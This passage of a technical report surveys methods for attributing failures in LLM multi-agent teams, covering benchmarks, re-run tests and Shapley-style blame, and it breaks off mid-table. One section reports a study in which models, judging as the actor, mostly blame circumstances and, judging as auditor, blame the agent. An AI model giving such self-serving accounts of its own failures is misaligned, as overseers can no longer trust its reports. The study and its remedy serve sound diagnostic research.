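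Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, build a dependency graph, as EMFA does, and then estimate how much each correction would help. A model writes a corrected version of the whole run. For each step i, the method joins the corrected steps up to i to the original steps after it and has a model predict the outcome. S(i) is the similarity between that outcome and the correct answer, and the credit for step i is

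ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

If correcting steps 1 to 3 gives a similarity of 0.4 and also correcting step 4 gives 0.9, step 4 gets 0.5. The calculation requires the correct answer, which is available for a benchmark but usually not for a live failure.

One reported case shows how the result can depend on the method. A Magentic-One team had to find the character missing from a piece of code. At step 8 the web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions, at step 9 the orchestrator passed them on without checking, and at step 12 another agent made up a solution from them. DCFA selects step 12, because correcting either earlier step would have reduced the problem without solving it. An engineer might reasonably repair step 9 too.

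In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a filter, DUOTRACE, to shorten the log before another method attributes the failure. The filter learns from successful runs what normal steps look like. In a failed run, it keeps the most unusual 20% of steps, along with the steps that directly called them or that they called. It improved all six attribution methods they tested, by an average of 11.2 percentage points in identifying the agent and 7.7 in identifying the step. However, a role change may look unusual without being a mistake, and the filter can't keep or flag a missing check because it isn't a step. The analyst should keep every role announcement, even if the filter drops it.

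*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that builds a description of each agent from its role and its steps, and judges each step in light of that description, which seems well suited to catching an agent that departs from its role. However, the model has only one role description per agent for the whole run. If C checks for half of the run and writes for the other half, that role description has to cover both and may fit neither very well.

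The table counts all failures in a benchmark equally, so its scores for EMFA, DCFA and A2P combine the published scores for the two kinds of team.

| Method | Benchmark | Right agent | Right step | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | Who&When | 63.6% | 32.1% | Zhang, Wang and colleagues |
| A2P, average of six models | Who&When | Not reported | 17.0% | Wang and colleagues |
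| DCFA, average of six models | Who&When | Not reported | 37.2% | Wang and colleagues |
| EMFA | Who&When | 69.0% | 44.6% | Liao and colleagues |
| DUOTRACE with CORRECT | Who&When | 72.3% | 50.0% | Zhang, Wang and colleagues |
| ASCon | TracerTraj | 81.0% | 63.3% | Jiang and colleagues |

ASCon's lead means little here, because TracerTraj is a different benchmark and Jiang and colleagues also trained on it. AgenTracer found the right step 22.4% of the time on TracerTraj, compared with 32.1% on Who&When.

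The Who&When scores aren't strictly comparable either. DCFA uses the correct answer, while EMFA doesn't. CORRECT, an existing attribution method, ran on Qwen3.5-plus, a much newer model than GPT-4o. It found 41.9% of the steps even without the filter. But a newer model isn't enough by itself to score that high, since with plain prompting GPT-5 found 16.3% of the steps and Qwen3.5-plus found 31.5%.

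The best methods now find the step responsible for a failure about half the time on the Who&When benchmark, up from roughly one time in seven in 2025. An analyst who repairs the step they identify will still be working on the wrong one about half the time.

### Are teams with less fixed roles harder to diagnose?

If changing roles make failures harder to trace, scores should be lower for CaptainAgent, which builds a new team for every task, than for Magentic-One, whose five agents never change. Two benchmarks, TraceElephant and Who&When, contain failures from both systems. The TraceElephant scores come from Chen and colleagues, whose investigator could browse the full trace and knew the correct answer. The Who&When scores come from EMFA.

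| Measure | CaptainAgent teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant, right agent | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| TraceElephant, right step | 30.6% | 30.8% |
| TraceElephant, average model calls per run | 20.5 | 29.3 |
| Who&When, right agent | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| Who&When, right step | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, average model calls per run | 9.6 | 28.8 |

TraceElephant shows almost no difference between CaptainAgent's teams and Magentic-One, but with only 85 and 91 failures in the two groups, the true difference could be as large as about 14 percentage points in either direction. The result also depends on the procedure, since halving correctly identified the responsible agent in 25.9% of failures for CaptainAgent's teams and 38.5% for Magentic-One.

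In Who&When, the teams built for each task look much easier when it comes to the step. The original step-by-step procedure showed the same gap, with 25.5% against 7.0% when the model knew the correct answer. Length is the obvious explanation, since the right step is easier to find among nine than among fifty. Wang and colleagues put the average log at 8.7 steps for CaptainAgent's teams and 51.6 for Magentic-One. (The second figure is well above the 28.8 model calls, presumably because a log can contain entries that aren't model calls.)

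Adjusting for chance doesn't settle the matter. EMFA's 50.0% is 2.6 times what random guessing achieves on CaptainAgent's logs, and its 32.8% is 7.8 times what guessing achieves on Magentic-One's, which makes Magentic-One look easier. But one can also ask how much of the gap between guessing and perfection the method closed:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

This gives 38% for CaptainAgent's teams and 30% for Magentic-One, which again makes CaptainAgent's teams look easier to diagnose. Comparing logs of the same length would be better. TraceElephant comes closer to this because its CaptainAgent runs are about twice as long as those in Who&When, and the responsible step is no longer easier to find in them than in Magentic-One's. CaptainAgent's runs are still shorter than Magentic-One's, so at equal length its teams might be slightly harder to diagnose, though this is a guess from two averages.

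More fundamentally, a controller assigns the work in both systems, so the comparison can't show what happens when agents negotiate their roles or change them partway through. No public benchmark seems to contain annotated failures from teams that do this. MAScope's decentralised traces are probably the closest match, but their labels give the kind of failure and not the responsible agent or step. So the claim that changing roles make attribution harder still depends on the arguments about duties and omissions, and nobody has measured the size of the effect.

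### How an investigator's role affects its verdict

Although the team's agents already have the context, letting them investigate their own failure is a problem because a model's verdict depends on whether it identifies itself as the one being judged.

In psychology, actor-observer asymmetry is people's tendency to blame circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's. For example, a driver who arrives late blames the traffic, while a waiting colleague blames the driver. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in language models in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*.

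GPT-5.1 wrote 200 accounts of failures with deliberately ambiguous causes, such as a timeout that could be due to a slow server or bad settings. Half involved a person and an agent, and half involved an agent that planned the work and another that carried it out. Each model then judged every account twice, once as the agent reviewing its own work and once as an outside auditor. Only the instructions changed. Each time, the model had to choose between an internal cause (the agent's own fault) and an external one.

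For the failures between two agents, the results per 100 accounts were:

| Model | Blames circumstances as actor, the agent as auditor | The reverse | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 3 | 26 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 | 5 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 8 | 39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 3 | 32 |
| QwQ-32B | 25 | 4 | 29 |

The verdict changes mostly go in the self-serving direction. Some changes are expected when a model is forced to choose in an ambiguous case, but random ones would go in both directions about equally often. For failures between a person and an agent, GPT-5.1 changed its verdict in only 6 of 100 cases, because it nearly always blamed the agent.

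The accounts are invented and have no right answer, so this test can show that verdicts are inconsistent but not which ones are wrong. Li and colleagues also ran a test in which the cause was known. An agent answered questions from documents that another stage had retrieved. A failure was external if the documents lacked the necessary evidence, and internal if they contained it but the answer was wrong. On financial questions, three existing models changed their verdict in 18% to 53% of cases when their role changed, and identified the cause correctly 43% to 55% of the time.

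ReTAS, the remedy Li and colleagues propose, is a small model trained to state the view its role suggests, argue against it from the evidence, and then reach a conclusion. It changed its verdict in 12.4% of the financial cases and was right in 71.2%. On database questions, it changed its verdict in 21.9% of cases and was right in 61.4%, so the bias was reduced but not eliminated. Li and colleagues warn that simply telling an agent to be objective tends to produce more defensive justifications.

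Li and colleagues tested only two positions, actor and auditor, and didn't study teams whose roles change. The problem is still likely to be awkward for such teams, because one agent can occupy both positions in a single run. In the market report, C audited A's figures at step 3 and was writing its own text by step 7. If asked at the end why the report was wrong, C could answer as a checker or as a writer, and that might determine whether it blamed B's arithmetic or its own absence from checking. An agent's explanation of a failure is therefore better treated as a claim to check than as a finding.

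### A working order for the analyst

The evidence suggests doing the reading in roughly this order:

1. Write down what the task required, without looking at the run, and find the step where the failure became visible. If the run never produced an answer, start from its last step.
2. Work backwards through the information each step used. Mark where the error entered, where agents passed it on or altered it, and whether anyone corrected it for a while. Look separately for stretches where agents kept repeating the same work.
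3. Go through the run again for omissions. List the checks that the task or an agent's stated duties called for, and look closely at every role change, since a dependency graph is likely to leave out announcements like C's. If the record doesn't show who had a duty, write that down instead of guessing.
4. Get a second opinion from a model outside the team. Give it the whole log to choose an agent, and then have it go through that agent's steps. If the log is too long, filter it first, but put back the role changes and any checks.
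5. Repeat the reading several times. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* found that varied samples from one model reflect the range of defensible verdicts, so a split result is informative. Replace role names with neutral identifiers in some of the readings, and see whether the suspect changes.
6. Keep a shortlist of perhaps two to four steps, each with the repair that would follow from it. If two suspects lead to the same repair, there may be no need to choose between them. Otherwise, re-run the team with each correction before changing anything permanently.

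## Testing a suspected cause by re-running the team

The record of the market report leaves two main suspected causes: B's wrong conversion at step 4 and C's move from checking to writing at step 6. To test B's step, an analyst can return the team to its state just before step 4, replace B's $36.4m with $44m, and let the agents continue. A correct published figure would suggest that B's mistake was decisive, but a single re-run is weak evidence because the agents may act differently on every attempt, so the team might have succeeded the second time without any correction.

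### The basic test

The re-run test gets around this by repeating the run with and without the correction:

1. Restore the state the team was in just before the suspected step.
2. Replace the suspected action with a correct one and let the agents continue to the end.
3. Repeat this many times from the same state.
4. Do the same number of re-runs with the original action left in place.
5. Subtract one failure rate from the other.

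effect = (share of uncorrected re-runs that fail) − (share of corrected re-runs that fail)

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this design to score language models on how well they investigate failures. In its simulated back office of an online shop, a single agent handles refunds, recalls and damaged stock. Thirteen models each read 62 failed runs and proposed one replacement action per run. The software then continued each run five times with the replacement and five times with the original action. The best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points.

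The uncorrected re-runs were an important comparison. When the software picked a step at random and changed nothing, 27.7% of the re-runs succeeded, even though Canale and Soulis had kept only failures that rarely recovered when restarted before the first irreversible action. Uncorrected re-runs can also reveal a harmful correction. In one run, the agent had sent an incomplete email at step 43. Most models corrected the email, and nearly all of those continuations succeeded, compared with one in five without the correction. Another model instead changed a refund at step 42. None of its five continuations succeeded, while three of the five uncorrected ones did.

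The uncorrected re-runs have to start from the same step as the corrected ones, because restarting earlier gives every later step another chance to go right. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that this can make an irrelevant early step look important. If the market report team starts again from step 1, B may get the conversion right at step 4, which would make A's figures look like the cause when they weren't. Shah's method has the agent redo a step without correcting it, and picks the latest step where this still makes a detectable difference. In the market report, that could well be step 9, where D published, if D sometimes decided to check the figures first when redoing the step.

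A successful correction also doesn't show that the corrected step caused the failure. Changing $36.4m to $44m in A's section at step 5 would fix the report too. The analyst still has to apply the earliest-mistake rule to choose between the two steps.

### Restoring the state

The restored state has to include the files, what each agent has read, and each agent's duties. The record provides these through its file versions, inputs and role entries. Researchers have found that it's easy to miss part of this state.

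In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved and restored 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program chose the actions instead of a language model, so any difference between runs had to come from the restoration. The saved copies of each state had identical hashes, but the restored runs still diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed. Saving and restoring that position removed every divergence.

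Only a step-by-step comparison with the original run revealed the problem. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, and the final result was the same every time, so comparing the copies or checking the final result would have missed it.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, had similar trouble with AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. Most of the 29 mismatches were minor, since 25 first diverged in the text of a login token's expiry. A live agent might still react to different text, so these differences aren't safe to ignore. When they also reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 runs matched.

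A run can pass all these checks and still differ from the original in a way that matters later. Liu and Lu rebuilt one run in two ways, and both versions matched the original. They then had each version log out and try an earlier login token. One version could still read and write with it. In the other, the current token happened to have the same value as the earlier one, so logging out had cancelled both and the attempt returned an error.

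Before trusting a restored state, an analyst should replay the recorded actions up to the suspected step and compare every observation with the original, as Canale and Soulis do. After that step the agents generate new actions, which usually can't be reproduced exactly. Shah notes that hosted models' outputs vary even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from word choice. In Shah's tests, a model running locally with a fixed seed and handling one request at a time did replay exactly.

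### What to change, and where

B's figure is in version 2 of the team's notes, and B may also have mentioned it in a message. If the analyst corrects only the message, A can still copy $36.4m from the notes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp make the general point that editing what an agent sees while leaving the damaged files in place measures only part of an error's effect.

The corrected figure should also appear to come from B, because agents might treat a correction differently if it arrived as a message from the analyst. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models explicitly corrected a wrong claim from their own reasoning 23 to 93 percentage points more often when researchers presented the identical text as coming from a user, a tool or a memory.

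Finally, the correction shouldn't contain advice. If it reads "$44m, and please check the other figures" instead of just "$44m", the re-run tests the reminder along with B's mistake. Canale and Soulis remove free text from the replacement actions so that the investigating model can't pass instructions to the agent.

### Why re-running added little on TraceElephant

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant so that investigators could re-run the failed teams, but re-running them improved the diagnosis only slightly. With re-execution, they found the right step in 33.3% of failures, up from 30.3% without it, and the right agent in 66.7%, up from 65.9%. That is about seven more steps and two more agents out of 220 failures. When the investigator didn't know the correct answer to the task, re-execution improved step accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

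Their procedure is much narrower than the re-run test, which probably explains most of this:

- The investigator first reads the trace and names at most three suspects. If the right step isn't among them, re-running can't find it.
- The software edits the input to the suspected step to steer the agent away from the mistake, so the agent may still make it.
- The software watches only the next three steps and doesn't run the task to completion.
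- The investigating model itself writes the description of what a correct step would have produced.

In the market report, the third step after B's conversion is step 7, where C writes about competitors. An investigator who stopped there would see the right figure in A's section but would not find out whether the team published a correct report.

Chen and colleagues chose the short window because they had found that longer continuations add random variation, and that many failures come from the system's design, so even a good correction may not lead to success many steps later. Those are sensible reasons for a quick check of one step, but they also mean that the three-point gain isn't evidence of how much a full re-run test would add.

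Canale and Soulis's results suggest that full re-runs provide information that reading doesn't. They ranked the 13 models by how often each chose the step most of the others had chosen, and again by how well its repairs worked. The two rankings correlated only loosely (0.43). GPT-6 Astra agreed with the consensus most often but ranked eighth for repairs. No differences between models' repair scores were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the exact ranks don't mean much.

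### When a correction changes who does what

Correcting B's step changes the figures and messages that follow in any team. In a self-organising team, unlike one with fixed roles, it can also change who does what. If the corrected step sets out the conversion in full, the other agents may conclude that B is good with numbers, and B may end up collecting the competitors' revenues as well, with nobody checking them. The report could then fail because of an error that wasn't in the original run.

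An analyst can separate these effects by running the test in two ways:

| Test | What happens after the correction | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Roles fixed | Agents keep the roles they had in the original run and change them at the same points | Would the correction have saved the run, given the division of labour it actually had? |
| Roles free | Agents choose their roles again | Would the correction have saved the run, given how the team reacts to it? |

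Statisticians call the roles-fixed quantity a controlled direct effect and the roles-free quantity a total effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp apply the same distinction to what an agent sees and the state of its files. Applying it to roles is a proposal that nobody seems to have tried on a real team. The closest published method may be C3, described in the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026). C3 fixes everything before one agent's decision, samples alternatives to that decision, and measures how well the team does afterwards. As the survey describes it, C3 doesn't fix the later division of labour, so it resembles the roles-free test.

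To hold roles fixed, the software can take each agent's role from the role record, put it in the agent's prompt, and block any attempt to change it. The agents still choose their words and actions within those roles. It's better to tie role changes to events than to step numbers, because a corrected run may be longer or shorter than the original. For example, C would move to writing once the section on market size was finished, whether at step 6 or step 8.

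Being held to a role may itself change how agents behave, so each test needs its own uncorrected re-runs. The following results are invented:

| Test | Uncorrected re-runs that fail | Corrected re-runs that fail | Effect | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles fixed | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.55 | ±0.25 |
| Roles free | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.30 | ±0.29 |

The margin comes from the usual formula for a difference between two proportions, where p₀ and p₁ are the failure rates without and with the correction and n is the number of re-runs of each kind:

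margin = 1.96 × √[ p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n ]

When roles are fixed, the plausible range for the effect is about 0.30 to 0.80, so B's mistake clearly contributed to the failure. When roles can change, the range is 0.01 to 0.59, which barely excludes zero.

The gap of 0.25 between the effects suggests that later role choices undo part of the benefit of correcting B. If so, giving B a calculator would help less than the roles-fixed test implies, and the team might also need a rule that keeps someone checking. But the gap's margin of error is about 0.39, wider than that of either effect because it combines the uncertainty of all four groups of re-runs. The true gap could be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.64, so 20 re-runs per group can't establish that there is one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.25, the analyst would need about 100 re-runs per group, or 400 in total.

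Even a well-established gap wouldn't prove that the correction changed anyone's role. Free role choice might cause new errors in many runs whether or not B's figure is right. Those errors would rarely change the outcome of the uncorrected re-runs, because most of those runs fail anyway, but they could make a corrected run fail when it would otherwise succeed. The analyst can test the two explanations by comparing the roles agents hold in the corrected and uncorrected runs. If an agent holds the checking duty at publication in 12 of the 20 uncorrected roles-free runs but only 4 of the corrected ones, the correction probably did affect the division of labour.

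The same approach can test whether a missing check caused the failure. The analyst leaves B's error in place but, at step 6, has C keep the duty to check the figures while it writes. The comparison runs restart from step 6 with C's original announcement. In the roles-fixed version, the software keeps the rest of the division of labour as it was. The analyst does not have to decide which of steps 5 to 9 should have contained the check, because C chooses when to act on the duty.

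### Comparing many complete runs

An analyst who has no likely cause to test can rerun the whole task many times and look for actions that are more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Software engineers call this spectrum analysis and use it to find faulty lines of code. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to agent teams in a method called FAMAS.

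FAMAS runs the failed task another 20 times. A language model turns each log into a list of entries that give the agent, its action and the resulting state, such as "web agent, searches for the paper, gets the wrong page". It then groups entries that mean the same thing. For each entry, let a be the number of failed runs that contain it, b the number of failed runs that don't, and c the number of successful runs that contain it. The core of the score is

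K = ½ [ a/(a + b) + a/(a + c) ]

The term a/(a + b) is the share of failures in which the action occurred, and a/(a + c) is the share of its runs that failed. FAMAS then adjusts K for the agent and for repetition:

score = α × K × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

Here γ is the share of the agent's runs in which it took this action, β is the action's share of everything the agent did, and α rises with the number of times m that the action occurs in the failed run under investigation:

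α = 1 + log m / log(1/λ)

The setting λ is 0.9. When FAMAS calculates K, a run in which the action occurs m times also adds λ^(m−1) to a or c instead of 1, so each repetition slightly reduces how much that run counts. Repetition raises α by far more. An action that occurs once has an α of 1, and one that occurs twice has an α of about 7.6, while the two agent factors together can multiply the score by 4 at most. FAMAS therefore gives much higher scores to actions that a team keeps repeating, which suits failures like a web search that repeatedly goes wrong, but should suit a single slip like B's much less.

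On the Who&When benchmark, FAMAS did better than the three reading procedures from the original study, even when GPT-4o knew the correct answers:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| FAMAS | 57.6% | 29.4% |
| The same re-runs, scored with the standard Ochiai formula | 54.4% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o reading the log, best result in each column | 54.6% | 19.7% |

FAMAS found the step at fault in 41.4% of Magentic-One's failures and 23.8% of those from CaptainAgent's teams, where it has less to compare because the logs are short. Liao and colleagues have since scored well above FAMAS on the same benchmark with EMFA, which doesn't re-run anything. Chen and colleagues couldn't reproduce FAMAS's published numbers, so I'd treat those numbers as provisional.

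Changing roles cause a more specific problem, which is easiest to see with the Ochiai formula:

Ochiai = a / √[ (a + b)(a + c) ]

Suppose a self-organising team does a task ten times and fails six times. In five of the failed runs and one of the successful ones, an agent estimates a figure that it couldn't find in any source. This function scores 5/√(6 × 6), or 0.83. But if the agents give it a different name each time, such as "market modeller", "gap analyst" or "data completer", each name that occurs in one failed run scores only 1/√(6 × 1), or 0.41. Ordinary writing, which occurs in all ten runs, scores 6/√(6 × 10), or 0.77. An analyst who counted role names would therefore rank harmless writing well above the suspected cause, estimating missing figures.

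Counting functions instead of role names, using the labelling procedure from earlier, solves this problem only partly for FAMAS, because the method groups entries by agent identifier before it compares their meaning. If a different agent does the estimating in each run, FAMAS splits that function into several possible causes, each with weak evidence, even when the role names are stable. An analyst of a self-organising team should pool each function across agents, then look up which agent performed it in the failed run. If the agents run on different models, it also helps to keep the per-agent counts, since one of the models may be the cause.

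The analyst can catch a missing check by adding it as a separate item, such as "published figures that nobody had checked since the last change", and scoring it like any other.

The method also needs successful runs. Ge and colleagues tried another standard formula, Tarantula, which found only 2.2% of the steps. They attribute this to its reliance on successful runs, which some tasks never produced. If every run fails, the Ochiai formula ranks functions only by how common they are. Even a high score shows only a correlation. A team may re-plan more often in failed runs because it is already in trouble, so the top suspects should still go through the re-run test.

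### Planting faults to check the method

An analyst can test a method of diagnosis by planting an error, since the cause of a natural failure is rarely known for certain. The analyst restores a successful run to a chosen step, inserts a single error, and lets the team continue. If the run now fails, the analyst should be able to find the error using that method.

Researchers already do this on a large scale. *AgenTracer* (2025) has a training set of more than 2,000 failures, some of them planted. Who&When Pro, as *ReCast* (2026) describes it, contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. Each began as a successful run and was included only if inserting one controlled error made it fail.

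A test that plants an error in a run has to keep the earlier steps the same. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Who&When Pro criticises AgenTracer for regenerating the whole run, because the early steps can then change, although nobody has reported how often that happens. In a self-organising team, the early role choices could change too, and the failure might then have nothing to do with the planted error.

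For such a team, the planted faults should include faults in roles as well as wrong facts. The analyst might take successful runs of the market report and garble the exchange rate in some, have C drop its checking duty without telling anyone in others, and make only a harmless change, such as renaming C, in the rest. If the method finds nearly all the garbled rates but few of the dropped duties, the analyst has reason to doubt its reports that no check was missing. If it identifies C as the cause of a failure when only C's name has changed, it is treating even harmless role changes as faults.

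Good results on planted faults don't guarantee the same on natural ones, because an inserted error may be more obvious than the mistakes agents make by themselves. Keeping only failed runs also leaves out every fault that the team noticed and repaired, for instance because another agent took over the checking. A dataset built this way therefore can't show how often role changes prevent a failure.

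### When re-running isn't practical

Re-running a team is slow. FAMAS took an average of 105 minutes per failure overall and 248 minutes for Magentic-One, including 136 minutes for the 20 re-runs. At that rate, the 80 re-runs in the market report example would take a team like Magentic-One about nine hours if they ran one after another from the beginning. Restarting partway through and running several at once would shorten this. Ge and colleagues found that spectrum analysis still works reasonably well with fewer re-runs. With 5 re-runs, FAMAS found an average of 46 steps out of 184, compared with 54 when it used 20. If a failure does little harm and is unlikely to recur, it may make more sense to repair the likely cause without testing it.

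Setting up a team so that it can be re-run can be harder than supplying the computing power for the re-runs. *DoVer* (2025) is a debugging method that edits a plan or message at a saved point and resumes the run. It covers only teams whose agents work in sequence or under a central orchestrator. Adding save points to existing systems took its developers considerable effort, and they expect more effort for teams whose agents act simultaneously, as they do in many self-organising teams.

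The model may also have changed since the failure. If the provider has replaced it, the re-runs test a different team. A possible sign of this is that a once-common failure rarely occurs in the uncorrected re-runs. A correction can then show only a small effect, at most 0.15 if 3 of 20 uncorrected runs fail. An analyst who expects to investigate failures later should pin the model version where the provider allows it.

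Some actions can't be repeated. D can't publish the same report 80 times, and other teams send emails or make payments. Shah uses simulated tools for this reason and leaves real side effects out of scope. For the market report, the software could save each finished report to a folder instead of publishing it. Web searches are harder to repeat because pages change. The software can't always return recorded results either, since a corrected run may search for something the original didn't. *CausalFlow* (2026) re-executes its repairs for programming and arithmetic tasks, but for browsing tasks it has a language model predict whether the repaired run would have succeeded. That prediction can help narrow the list of suspected causes, but the model makes it by reading the trace, without re-running the team.

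## When the failure belongs to several agents or to none

The re-run test corrects one action at a time, so it finds a cause only when a single correction changes the outcome. A verdict that names one agent and one step misdescribes at least three patterns of failure:

- Joint causes: the failure needed two lapses. In the market report, B's wrong conversion reached readers only because C had stopped checking.
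- Duplicated causes: either of two errors was enough. Suppose B's conversion is wrong and C also invents a competitor's revenue. The report is wrong if either error remains.
- Diffuse causation: many actions, each reasonable by itself, add up to the failure.

Most automated methods still return one agent and one step, as the judge model in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) does. Wang and colleagues defend giving a single answer because it identifies the most useful place to make a repair. That works for joint causes, where one correction would have saved the run, but not for duplicated causes.

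*VerifyMAS* (2026) lets a model name one agent, several or none as responsible for a failure, and tells it to leave out agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions. The resulting list doesn't show how much each agent contributed.

### Dividing the blame with Shapley values

The Shapley value, which Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a group's result among its members. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes it as the only fair division rule in cooperative games. "Fair" means, among other things, that the shares add up to the whole, interchangeable members get equal shares, and a member that never makes a difference gets nothing.

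To apply it to a failure, start from a run with every fault corrected. Put the faults back one at a time, and note how much each raises the chance of failure as it goes in. A fault's share is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

There are n faults, and the sum runs over every group S of faults that doesn't contain fault i. v(S) is the probability that the run fails with the faults in S left in place and the others corrected. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the n faults in which exactly the faults in S come before i.

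| Faults left in place | Joint causes | Duplicated causes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| B's only | Succeeds | Fails |
| C's only | Succeeds | Fails |
| Both | Fails | Fails |

The market report's failure has joint causes, B's conversion and C's missed check. If the faults are put back one at a time, the report fails only once both are present. Each fault comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets a share of one half. Under the earliest-mistake rule, only B is at fault. Testing one correction at a time gives each fault the full effect of 1, for a total of 2, a form of double counting that Shah points out.

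With duplicated causes, whichever fault is put back first is enough to cause the failure, so each again gets one half. But correcting only B's error or only C's invented figure leaves the other in the report. If the later steps are simply re-run, neither correction prevents the failure, so there is no decisive error. This assumes that C invents the figure in every re-run. If C did so in only 60% of re-runs, correcting B's error would prevent the failure in the other 40%.

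Joint causes and duplicated causes receive the same shares, but joint causes need only one repair and duplicated causes need two. An analyst should therefore report the table of outcomes along with the shares.

### Estimating the shares from re-runs

In a real team, v(S) is a failure rate that the analyst has to estimate. The roles-fixed test in the previous section had invented results of 14 failures in 20 with both faults in place, and 3 in 20 with B's conversion corrected. Suppose that 5 in 20 fail when C keeps checking but B's error remains, and 2 in 20 fail with both faults corrected. The shares are then

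B: ½ × [(0.25 − 0.10) + (0.70 − 0.15)] = 0.35

C: ½ × [(0.15 − 0.10) + (0.70 − 0.25)] = 0.25

Together, the two faults account for 0.60 of the 0.70 failure rate, and the remaining 0.10 has some other cause. B's share is larger by 0.10, but the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 0.25, so 80 re-runs are too few to tell which fault contributed more.

The number of combinations doubles with each additional fault. Ten faults have 1,024 combinations, which takes 20,480 runs at 20 runs per combination. Shah avoids this by sampling random orders, each paired with its reverse. He doesn't use the common shortcut of abandoning an order partway through, because it can skip a late step that determines the outcome. His version also measures something slightly different, because the agent redoes the other steps instead of having them corrected. A share then measures how much worse an action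 was than what the agent would usually have done.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises the further difficulty that an agent's contribution depends on the workflow around it. C can't check a conversion that B hasn't made, so some orders of adding agents make no sense. Adding faults back to a complete run mostly avoids this problem if the analyst holds the roles fixed. Otherwise, each combination of faults may produce a different division of labour.

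### How close each fault came to being decisive

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that does distinguish joint causes from duplicated ones. An act's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that act. If an act isn't a cause at all, its degree is 0. In an election won 6–5, any of the six winning voters could have changed the result alone, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. In an 11–0 election, five others would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

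| Case | Shapley value of each | Degree of responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|
| Joint causes, two faults | 1/2 | 1 |
| Duplicated causes, two faults | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Winning voters, 6–5 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Winning voters, 11–0 | 1/11 | 1/6 |

Degrees of responsibility don't add up to a fixed total, so they can't divide the blame for a failure, but they may be closer to how people think about blame. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on responsibility within groups. In those experiments, Chockler and Halpern's measure of degree of responsibility predicted participants' judgements better than a simple counterfactual test did.

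Their approach can also handle an error that never reached the result. Suppose A had ignored B's $36.4m and made up a figure of $50m. Correcting either error alone would still leave a wrong figure, so the Shapley calculation treats them as duplicated causes and gives B one half, even though nobody used B's figure. In a similar case from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Once their model includes which rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree of responsibility is 0. For an agent team, the record of which file versions each step used provides the equivalent information. An analyst should leave unused errors out of the calculation, though B's arithmetic would still be worth fixing.

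Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. They define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it could have expected its act to have, given what it knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which one. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10.

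D did not check the market report, and that omission has a degree of responsibility of 1 because a check would have prevented the failure. But D had seen C promise to check the figures. If that made an uncaught error only 2% likely from D's point of view, D's degree of blame is about 0.02. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may instead consider what someone should have known. That depends on D's duties, and a rule requiring D, as publisher, to confirm C's check would make D's blame much higher.

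### Blame for a period in a role

Duties also determine which omissions belong in the calculation. A and D could have caught B's error just as C could. If each missed check counts as a fault, the failure needed four faults, and A, B, C and D get a quarter each. The role record justifies leaving out A and D and giving C one half. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a related refinement, in which judgements about causes take into account what is normal. In a team, whether an agent's inaction is abnormal depends in large part on its duties.

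If the record shows that nobody had the duty to check after step 6, no agent can receive C's half. The analyst can assign that half to the protocol, which allowed the team to publish without a checker, and B keeps the other half.

When agents change roles, the analyst should also calculate a share for each period an agent spends in a role. Suppose the report fails for two reasons. C still had the duty to check B's conversion but didn't, so B's error got through. C's section on competitors also contains an invented figure, which alone would have spoiled the report.

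| What the analyst counts | B, as calculator | C, as checker | C, as writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods in a role | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Whole agents | 0 | 1 for both roles together | |

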